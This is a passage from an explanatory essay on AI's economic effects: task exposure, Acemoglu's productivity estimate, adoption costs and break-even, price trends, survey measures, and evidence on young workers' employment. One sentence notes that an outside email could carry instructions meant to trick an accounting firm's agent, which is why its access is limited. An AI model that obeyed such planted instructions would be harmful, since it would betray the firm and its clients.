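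*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) illustrates this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required more skill, and their wages fell while their numbers rose. Both occupations could have had equally high exposure scores.

Autor and Thompson's paper *Expertise* tests the idea across many occupations. According to a summary from MIT, automation raised wages and reduced employment where it removed inexpert tasks, and did the opposite where it removed expert ones. This evidence is a stronger basis for predictions than two well-chosen examples, but it comes from earlier waves of automation. To apply it to language models, we need to know which tasks they will take over and how expert those tasks are within each job, since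 the same task can be among the hardest in one occupation and among the easiest in another.

The March 2026 lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (Autor, 2026) contrast ride-hailing with accounting. Ride-hailing technology removed the need for expertise but left people to do the driving, while accounting technology removes supporting tasks and leaves the expert work. If agents start to do that expert work as well, accounting could become more like ride-hailing, with more accountants each earning less.

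### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024) used exposure scores to estimate how much AI would raise US productivity over ten years. The estimate relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, in which small cost savings on some tasks raise the economy's productivity by those tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the average saving. For example, a 10% saving on tasks that make up 5% of costs raises productivity by 0.5%.

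Acemoglu took 19.9% of tasks to be exposed, based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and weighted by economic value. Of these, 23% would be worth automating within the decade, a figure from research on computer vision. The average cost saving on those tasks was 14.4%. Multiplying the three gives

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66% over the whole ten years, less than 0.07% a year. The result is so small mainly because the first two figures leave only 4.6% of the economy's tasks for AI to affect.

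All three inputs can be disputed. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but puts 40% of labour income in exposed jobs. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, so it includes all the pay in a job that is 51% exposed and none of the pay in one that is 49% exposed. The pay of the ten-task accountant above wouldn't count.

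Falling prices could make far more than 23% of the exposed tasks worth automating, and better models could save more on each one. But a saving measured on an isolated task leaves out the handovers the task needs in a real job. The table changes one input at a time. Apart from Penn Wharton's 40%, the changed values are only illustrations.

| Change | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
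|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton's exposure figure | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.32% |
| Cheaper AI | 19.9% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.43% |
| Better models | 19.9% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.32% |
| Handovers use up half the saving | 19.9% | 23% | 7.2% | 0.33% |

No single change has a dramatic effect on the estimate, but several together can, because the inputs are multiplied. Doubling all three raises the gain eightfold, to about 5.3%. Better and cheaper models could well raise all three at once, so testing them separately makes the estimate look more robust than it is.

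The multiplication is also an approximation that works only for small savings. In METR's example, Claude cuts the time for 11% of American work by 80%. Multiplying gives a gain of about 9%, roughly half of what economists get with their usual assumption that people do more of whatever becomes cheaper. At savings of 14.4%, the two methods give nearly the same result, but an economist who expects AI to do most of a task at almost no cost needs a different formula.

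The blog post *contra acemoglu on ai* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones from the start. The three inputs describe existing tasks becoming cheaper. They leave out new kinds of work, and AI that speeds up research and so raises productivity everywhere. Given inputs from 2024, 0.66% may still be a reasonable estimate of the gains from making existing tasks cheaper. But quoting it as AI's total effect assumes that new products and faster science will add almost nothing in ten years, and the exposure scores contain no evidence about that.

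## From available technology to actual use

In his estimate of adoption, Acemoglu assumes that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. The figure comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 paper on visual tasks by Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, where checking whether ingredients are fresh makes up about 6% of the bakers' work. A camera and a trained model could do the checking. But the bakers earn \$48,000 each, so the bakery could save at most about \$14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to build and maintain. They made the same comparison across the US economy and found that the tasks worth automating at the prices of the time accounted for about 23% of the pay for exposed visual tasks.

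Costs also differ greatly between tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which examines over 420 visual tasks, notes that one job duty may involve 20 separate checks with two possible answers each, while another needs a single system that can tell 500 animal species apart.

### What a firm has to do first

Before the accounting firm can use its agent on client work, someone has to connect it to the tax software and the client records, some of which are scanned paper. The firm may need its clients' permission to share those records with an AI company. It also has to limit what the agent can open and send, because an email from outside could contain instructions meant to trick it. The firm's insurer has to agree to cover the agent's mistakes. Staff then have to learn what to delegate and how to check the results, and managers have to change who does what. All of this is harder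 if the staff suspect that the agent will replace them.

Better models lower some of these barriers much more than others.

| Barrier | How better models help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and integration | Agents can write the connecting code and read untidy files | Someone has to decide which records are right and test the result |
| Access to data | Models need fewer examples of the firm's work | Owners can refuse permission, and some knowledge exists only in people's heads |
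| Security | Models may become harder to trick | An agent with more access can do more damage |
| Law and liability | Good results give regulators a reason to change the rules | Legislatures, courts and insurers take time to act |
| Retraining | Staff can give instructions in ordinary language | Staff have to learn when to rely on each new model |
| Reorganisation | Agents can take over longer stretches of work | Managers have to change duties, budgets and approvals |
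| Trust and resistance | Fewer errors give people less reason for doubt | People who expect to lose pay or status may object more as the system improves |

Doctronic needed Utah to waive some rules no matter how accurate its AI was, and most of the state's medical licensing board still opposed the pilot. Inside firms, Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that employees report larger gains where AI fits existing systems and managers actively support its use. This is only a correlation, and managers may give the most support to tools that already work.

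### The break-even condition

A firm gains from a system if the yearly saving exceeds the running cost plus the fixed cost, spread over the years the system will last:

$$Ns > Nr + m + \frac{F}{T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks a year and $s$ is the saving on each task before paying for the AI, after allowing for checks and errors. The AI costs $r$ per task to run and $m$ a year to maintain. Setting it up costs $F$, and it lasts $T$ years. If $s$ is larger than $r$, the firm breaks even when

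$$N = \frac{m + F/T}{s - r}$$

In the earlier example, a task that cost \$100 when a person did it cost \$64 on average with the agent, including \$1 to run the agent. So $s$ is \$37 and $r$ is \$1. Suppose that set-up costs \$90,000, the system lasts three years, and upkeep costs \$6,000 a year. The fixed cost is \$36,000 a year, so a firm needs to do 1,000 tasks a year to break even. The table compares a large firm that does 20,000 tasks a year with a small one that does 400.

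| Assumption | Tasks a year to break even | Large firm's yearly gain | Small firm's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1,000 | \$684,000 | −\$21,600 |
| Running cost 13 times lower | 975 | \$702,000 | −\$21,200 |
| Agent succeeds 98% of the time instead of 90% | 484 | \$1,452,000 | −\$6,200 |
| Set-up costs \$15,000 instead of \$90,000 | 306 | \$709,000 | \$3,400 |

The large firm would gain from using the agent in every row of the table. It would probably pay more for set-up because it has more people to train, but even at \$900,000 it would gain \$414,000 a year. For the small firm, much cheaper computing makes almost no difference, and even a far more accurate agent would cost more than it saves. The small firm gains only when set-up becomes cheap, for instance if the company that sells its tax software builds the connection once and spreads the cost over thousands of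 customers.

Some firms also have good reason to wait. A firm with 1,100 tasks a year would gain \$3,600 a year by building its own system now. If a \$15,000 product is likely to appear next year, the firm could gain \$28,600 a year by waiting to buy it. Rapid progress can therefore delay adoption among firms near the break-even point, even though they would profit from using what is already available.

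In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with at least \$1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and this share was similar for large and small organisations. These results are what one would expect if running costs grow with volume while set-up costs are a greater burden for small firms, though large companies also differ from small ones in industry and technical staff.

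### A 13-fold fall in price

Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

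Other methods give lower estimates of how fast prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market for text and code models, not only the cheapest adequate one. After adjusting for quality, Zhu finds that the list price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a wide margin of error. The prices of existing models fell only about 7% a year, so nearly all the benefit went to buyers who switched to new ones. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell at all. But Zhu says the data can't test Epoch's estimate, because they include few of the cheapest models and rely on token counts from a single date.

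A firm's savings therefore depend on which models it buys and what it uses them for. A firm that repeats the same task and always moves to the cheapest model that is good enough may see its costs fall about as fast as Epoch's figure, but it has to test each new model before relying on it. Costs may rise for a firm that always buys the best model and gives it harder work, as they did at the software company that doubled its pull requests. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, says firms' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

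Lower computing costs matter most for long agent tasks. If the accounting firm's agent cost \$37 a task to run, it would save nothing, however many tasks it did. If that cost fell 13-fold, to \$2.85, the agent would save about \$34 a task.

Svanberg and colleagues' estimate is out of date for a different reason. They assumed that a firm would have to adapt a vision model to each task, but a baker today can photograph the flour and ask a general-purpose model about it, which removes much of the fixed cost. The share of visual tasks worth automating is probably well above 23% now, but multiplying it by 13 a year would be a mistake, because the baker still has to take the photograph, and that takes at least as long as looking at the flour.

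### Electric factories and the J-curve

Economists who expect AI's effects to take decades often cite Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s.

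David's explanation is that factories had to change their layout. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts running through the building, and the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build cheaper single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But few owners would tear down a profitable factory to do this, so the change came first in growing industries that were building new plants anyway.

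An accounting firm that gives its agent four tasks and changes nothing else is like the factory owner who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. If the analogy holds, AI's small effects on output today are weak evidence about its effects after firms have reorganised.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson add that official statistics mismeasure productivity during the transition. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 reports a week. The firm takes ten of them off this work for a year to redesign its procedures, and output falls to 90. The statistics record a 10% fall in productivity because they count the ten people's hours but not the value of the new procedures. The next year, all 100 employees write reports again and produce 115 a week. The statistics record a 28% rise, although the firm is only 15% more productive than at the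 start. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that correcting for such hidden investment in computers and software would put US productivity about 16% above the official level at the end of 2017.

However, flat productivity fits both a heavy hidden investment and a technology that doesn't help much, so researchers have to look for the investment to tell the two apart. McKinsey's survey provides a little evidence of it. Nearly three-quarters of the "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its value significant, said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But there were only 92 high performers, and because McKinsey chose them by their results, the comparison can't show that redesign caused the profit. If most firms have yet to start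 redesigning their workflows, the J-curve doesn't explain their flat results.

### How fast AI will spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for slow diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and diffusion, which includes both early adoption and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Benchmarks measure the invention, so a jump in scores is weak evidence about the later stages. In this view, AI will change society only as fast as it is adopted, as electricity and the car did, however fast laboratories improve their models.

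Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in uses where mistakes are dangerous, because the evidence those uses need takes years to collect. They also distinguish access from use. *AI as Normal Technology* discusses a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. More than a billion people use it, on phones and computers they already had, and AI companies' revenues have grown very rapidly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with \$433 million in all of 2023. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Companies can also reorganise quickly, like the one that doubled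 its pull requests within a year.

The most important objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI agent can do some of the work of installing AI, whereas an electric motor could not rewire a factory. An agent can write the code that connects two systems, convert old records and draft the training manual. In the break-even formula, this lowers $F$, the cost that keeps small firms out. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying a piece of software because coding agents could help them build it themselves. New firms could also design their work around agents from the start and take customers from firms that don't adapt.

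AI agents can't yet do all of an employee's work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Even if an agent did, someone would still have to grant it access, accept liability and decide which department gives up its budget. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey concludes that "the limiting factor is increasingly the organization's ability to absorb change".

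The historical estimate of decades is therefore too long for software and other digital work, where agents can do much of the set-up and failed experiments do little harm. The historical analogy is a better guide to medicine, law and public services, where most of the delay comes from rules, the need for evidence and questions of responsibility. A forecast of one adoption date for the whole economy will be wrong for at least one of these groups.

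### What adoption surveys ask

Data from 2026 can support very different claims about how widely businesses use AI, depending on what is measured. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) charts the answers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares them with data from Ramp, which uses its transaction records to count the businesses that paid for an AI product during the month. Gallup asks employees about their own use (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). The GenAI Adoption Tracker also estimates hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*).

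| What the survey counts | Result | Period in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function | 89% | May–June | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI that month | 55.9% | September | Benaich |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter | Kemp |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | September–October | Kent Applied |
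| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Third quarter | Kemp |
| Share of all US working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | May | Nordqvist |
| Organisations that credit AI with any operating profit | 37% | May–June | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Organisations that credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit, and significant value | 6% | May–June | Tinkoff and colleagues |

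Much of the gap between 89% and 24.6% comes from the size of the firms. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than \$1 billion in revenue, where one team's regular use of AI is enough for a respondent to answer yes. The Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing business the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figure as more than half of all businesses, but it covers only the businesses in Ramp's data, which may be unusually keen on new software.

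A change in a survey's wording can look like a change in AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which many firms may have taken to exclude marketing or bookkeeping. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, shows that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025, and about 30% did by February 2026, when the question covered any business function. By October 2026, the share was 40.7%. Only the rise from 30% to 40.7% is evidence of growth. A September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo had used answers to the old question to suggest that large firms were retreating from AI. The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which may make later figures hard to compare with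 earlier ones.

Of firms with one to four employees, 23.3% used AI, a slightly higher share than among firms with five to 19, so the smallest firms don't lag as far behind as the break-even example might suggest. This survey counts a chatbot subscription, which needs almost no set-up, the same as an agent that handles every client's tax return.

Measures of time avoid that problem. In May 2026, 45.2% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3% of working hours and saved an estimated 2.2% of them. That is about 21 minutes saved per hour of use, or just under two hours a week for an average user. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 adults, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. These are the workers' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed that people can believe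 AI saves them time when it actually slows them down. Use still takes up a small share of working hours, but it is growing fast, since 6.3% is nearly twice the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for 2024.

Profit is the most demanding measure. Eighty per cent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, but 37% said their organisations had seen any effect on profit, about the same as a year earlier. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. Bottlenecks in code review can cancel out individual gains. Even real gains may not raise profit if competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers, or if employees use the saved time for themselves. A yes-or-no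 question about profit also can't detect a growing effect at firms that already answered yes.

Firms' plans to use AI have become a fairly good guide to how many will be using it six months later. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares the Census Bureau's figures for expected and actual use. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. These figures cover only whether a firm uses AI at all. Forecasting the effect on an occupation would require asking firms what share of the occupation's work they expect to hand over to AI, then checking later how much they did.

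## From use at work to employment and pay

Suppose every accounting firm adopts an agent and the average accountant finishes 50% more tax returns. If clients need as many returns as before, the industry needs a third fewer accountants. But firms can charge less for each return, and some people who used to fill in their own forms may start paying for help. Higher output per worker can therefore raise or lower employment, depending on how much more work customers want done.

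### Productivity, prices and demand

Economists describe customers' response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In the simplest case, labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If output per worker rises by a fraction $g$, the price falls to $1/(1+g)$ of its old level, and with an elasticity of $e$, sales grow by a factor of $(1+g)^e$. Each worker now produces $1+g$ times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

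$$\frac{(1+g)^e}{1+g} = (1+g)^{e-1}$$

| Rise in output per worker | Employment if sales don't respond ($e=0$) | If $e=0.5$ | If $e=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −3% | −1.5% | +1.5% |
| 20% | −17% | −9% | +10% |
| 50% | −33% | −18% | +22% |
| 200% | −67% | −42% | +73% |

A larger productivity gain makes the change in employment bigger but doesn't reverse it, so knowing only how much AI speeds up accounting isn't enough to tell whether accounting jobs will grow or shrink. In practice, the elasticity of demand also changes. When tax help is expensive, a lower price may attract many new clients, but it may attract few once nearly everyone who wants help has it. An industry can therefore add jobs for years and then start to lose them, even if AI improves at a steady pace.

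The result also depends on how much of the saving reaches customers. Suppose wages make up half the cost of a return, and the other costs per return stay the same. A 50% rise in output per worker lowers the price by only 17%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise 31% and employment falls 12%, whereas the simple formula gives a 22% rise in employment. The same happens if labour is the only cost but firms keep half the saving as profit. In either case, employment would hold steady only if the elasticity were about 2.2.

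The formula also holds wages fixed. If firms want more accountants and few people are qualified, pay rises, which makes tax returns more expensive and limits the growth in jobs. The formula also covers only one industry, so it leaves out the jobs created elsewhere when clients pay less for tax advice and spend the difference on other things. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 6 to 16 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, although the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Only about one in seven of those workers could move with little or no retraining, so many could lose out even if total employment grows.

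More basically, the formula assumes that every return still takes some of an accountant's time. If an agent can do the whole job, extra demand creates work only for agents. With an elasticity above 1, the formula then predicts unlimited employment for accountants as $g$ grows without limit, when the right answer is zero.

### Danish pay records

Nobody has good estimates of the elasticity for most of the work AI can do, so researchers look directly for changes in employment and pay. Some of the most detailed data come from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. They chose 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, in which, according to ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, a chatbot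 could save time on at least one task. Within each occupation, they compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, but they had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. After accounting for such differences, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Employers may not reward gains they did nothing to bring about, and some workers may benefit through easier work.

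Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who had changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that chatbots raise pay, since people often change occupation to earn more.

The survey also found work that the elasticity formula leaves out. About 8% of users whose employers did not promote chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% of users whose employers did. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Of the teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

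Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is good evidence that firms' own use of chatbots did not cause the fall. Firms that had not adopted AI might still have hired less because they expected to need fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers were small, partly because almost no non-users reported any effect on their earnings. But they surveyed people who had jobs in these occupations, so their answers can't represent graduates who weren't hired.

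The absence of an effect by 2024 is weak evidence about later years. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3% in the first version of the paper. Under the formula, that gain would lower employment by about 1.5% with an elasticity of 0.5 and raise it by about 1.5% with an elasticity of 1.5. Either change is too small for the study to rule out. The records also end before agents became common, and firms take time to change their staffing. If agents later raised output per worker by 30%, an elasticity of 0.5 would imply a 12% fall in employment. The Danish results do refute the claim that chatbots had already caused large losses of pay or working hours among the people using them.

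### Young Americans in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a larger decline among young workers in the United States. It used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, and an August 2026 update covers millions of workers up to June. Using the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, the study compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations with workers of the same age in other occupations.

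From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell about 11% in the exposed group and grew about 10% in the other. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would have grown 10% too, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19%, as reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a hospital instead, that one decision can widen the gap from both sides.

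Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy. Base pay has changed little, though their pay data exclude bonuses and shares. Average pay is also a poor guide because it goes up when a firm stops hiring juniors, even if no one's pay changes.

Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible for the fall in young people's employment. The fall is largest in occupations where workers use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists. The losses are also concentrated in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well.

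Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI. In 2025 they had reported a 16% relative decline after removing changes that affected whole firms. Similar estimates in the revision still show a decline but depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation.

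Government records also show a decline. Tucker (2026) of the US Census Bureau reports in *You're (not) Hired* that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed fifth of industries and states, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The result doesn't depend on ADP's customers or on occupational labels, because Tucker used government records and measured exposure by industry and state. But hiring fell immediately, when models could do much less office work than later ones, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI.

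### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and outsourcing

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) and a second team found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those two dates, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The decline started before firms had AI, so AI can't have caused it.

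Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by controlling for how sensitive jobs are to interest rates. With these controls, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024, when more firms were using AI and the models were better. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Tucker estimates that rate increases could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025. Interest rates were probably part of the cause, but they do not explain well why the gap grew from 15% to 19% in the following year.

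Hiring after the pandemic is another possible cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* says technology companies expanded sharply in the early 2020s and then cut back. But only about one in ten young graduates works in technology, and the gap in ADP's records remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the end of a hiring boom does not fully explain the later decline.

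Outsourcing is harder to rule out. Jobs that can be done entirely on a computer are exposed to AI, but they are also easy to do from home or move to another country. Remote work can make it harder to train juniors, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff. The pattern remains after controlling for remote work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). But such controls address outsourcing only indirectly, since firms can also move work abroad that their staff do in an office.

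A fall in exposed jobs doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Exposure scores measure what AI could do, and jobs with high scores tend to share other traits too. A simple comparison with less exposed jobs attributes the effects of those traits to AI. Adjusting for these traits can create the opposite error. If AI mainly affects jobs that people can do remotely, adjusting for the difference between remote and other jobs also removes part of AI's effect.

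### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

The 1.5 million figure comes from comparing white-collar employment with a past trend, and its only measure of exposure to AI is the label "white-collar". If white-collar employment had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend since 2019, that would produce the whole gap. An ageing population could account for some of that slowdown.

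A general slump is an unlikely explanation, because white-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 came soon after a period of unusually heavy hiring, and the researchers name the end of that period and higher interest rates as possible causes. A comparison between industries bears more directly on AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it barely changed.

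The study's title, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, and its subtitle, which describes "how AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", are less cautious. NPR headlined an interview about the study *AI is making it hard for young people to find work, report says* (Martin, 2026). None of these indicates that much of the gap might have appeared without AI.

### Why fewer hires are hard to see

Suppose an accounting firm has 100 accountants. Fifteen leave each year, and it normally replaces them with 15 graduates. If it hires only five, it shrinks by 10% in a year without dismissing anyone, and its graduate intake falls by two-thirds. The ten unfilled jobs are harder to count than ten layoffs would be, because people know when they have been laid off, but no applicant can tell who would have been hired. Researchers have to estimate how many people the firm would otherwise have hired, and their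 estimate depends on the trend or comparison group they choose.

Unemployment figures can miss the change too, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but never became one isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. This limitation applies to SIEPR's finding that unemployment among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations has risen 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

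Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided this problem by looking at everyone aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who had left education. Because graduate unemployment rises every summer, they used a national household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Official figures generally count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also added graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking.

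This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but neither measure showed a statistically significant increase in 2026. A general household survey includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could have missed a modest rise. The result is also compatible with the gap in ADP's records if many graduates found jobs, though perhaps not the ones they trained for, in less exposed occupations, where young people's employment grew.

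Layoffs are easier to count, but their causes can be unclear. SIEPR notes that some companies that blame AI for layoffs seem to be correcting earlier over-hiring or raising money to invest in AI. In the second case, people lose their jobs because of spending on AI, even though AI hasn't taken over any of their work.

### Adoption dates and advance predictions

The ADP study uses detailed payrolls, but it compares occupations by what AI could do in them rather than comparing firms by their actual use of AI. The Danish study has data on both payrolls and actual use, but it didn't record exactly when people started using AI, and its data end in 2024. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, also found a fall in junior employment. They identify firms that use AI from the skills requested in job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard question how well advertisements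 reflect the use of ordinary chatbots.

SIEPR cites another study in which employment at firms that bought AI for their business grew 10% over the next two years. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs overall. Firms that are already growing may buy more software. A firm that cuts its prices can also win clients from its rivals, so its sales respond much more strongly to price than the industry's do. The rivals may then lose as many jobs as the firm adds.

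Better evidence would link several years of each firm's payroll, broken down by age and occupation, to the date the firm began using AI and how heavily it used AI for each kind of work. The comparison would be most convincing if the start date did not depend on the firm's plans. For example, a tax-software company might switch on an agent for customers in one state six months before customers in another. Researchers would then have to add up employment across the whole industry, including rivals and new firms, to separate new jobs from jobs that moved between firms.

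Predictions made before the data arrive also help, because almost any result can be explained afterwards. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two of McKinsey's annual surveys. In the earlier one, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in the later one, 14% said it had. That suggests managers overestimated AI's short-term effect on their workforce, although the two surveys may not have reached the same people and the figures don't show how large the cuts were.

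Longer-term forecasts need the same precision. HR Dive describes a scenario from Indeed's Hiring Lab in which AI replaces tasks and unemployment in the information sector reaches as much as 21.2% by 2032. The number is specific enough to check, but without a probability for the scenario, a lower figure in 2032 wouldn't show that the forecasters had been wrong.

The competing explanations for the gap among young workers lead to different predictions. If high interest rates caused it, it should narrow as borrowing gets cheaper. If AI caused it, it should widen most at firms that hand whole tasks to agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish updated figures every month, so people on each side could predict now how far above or below 19% the gap will be in June 2027.

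## From capability tests to claims about risk

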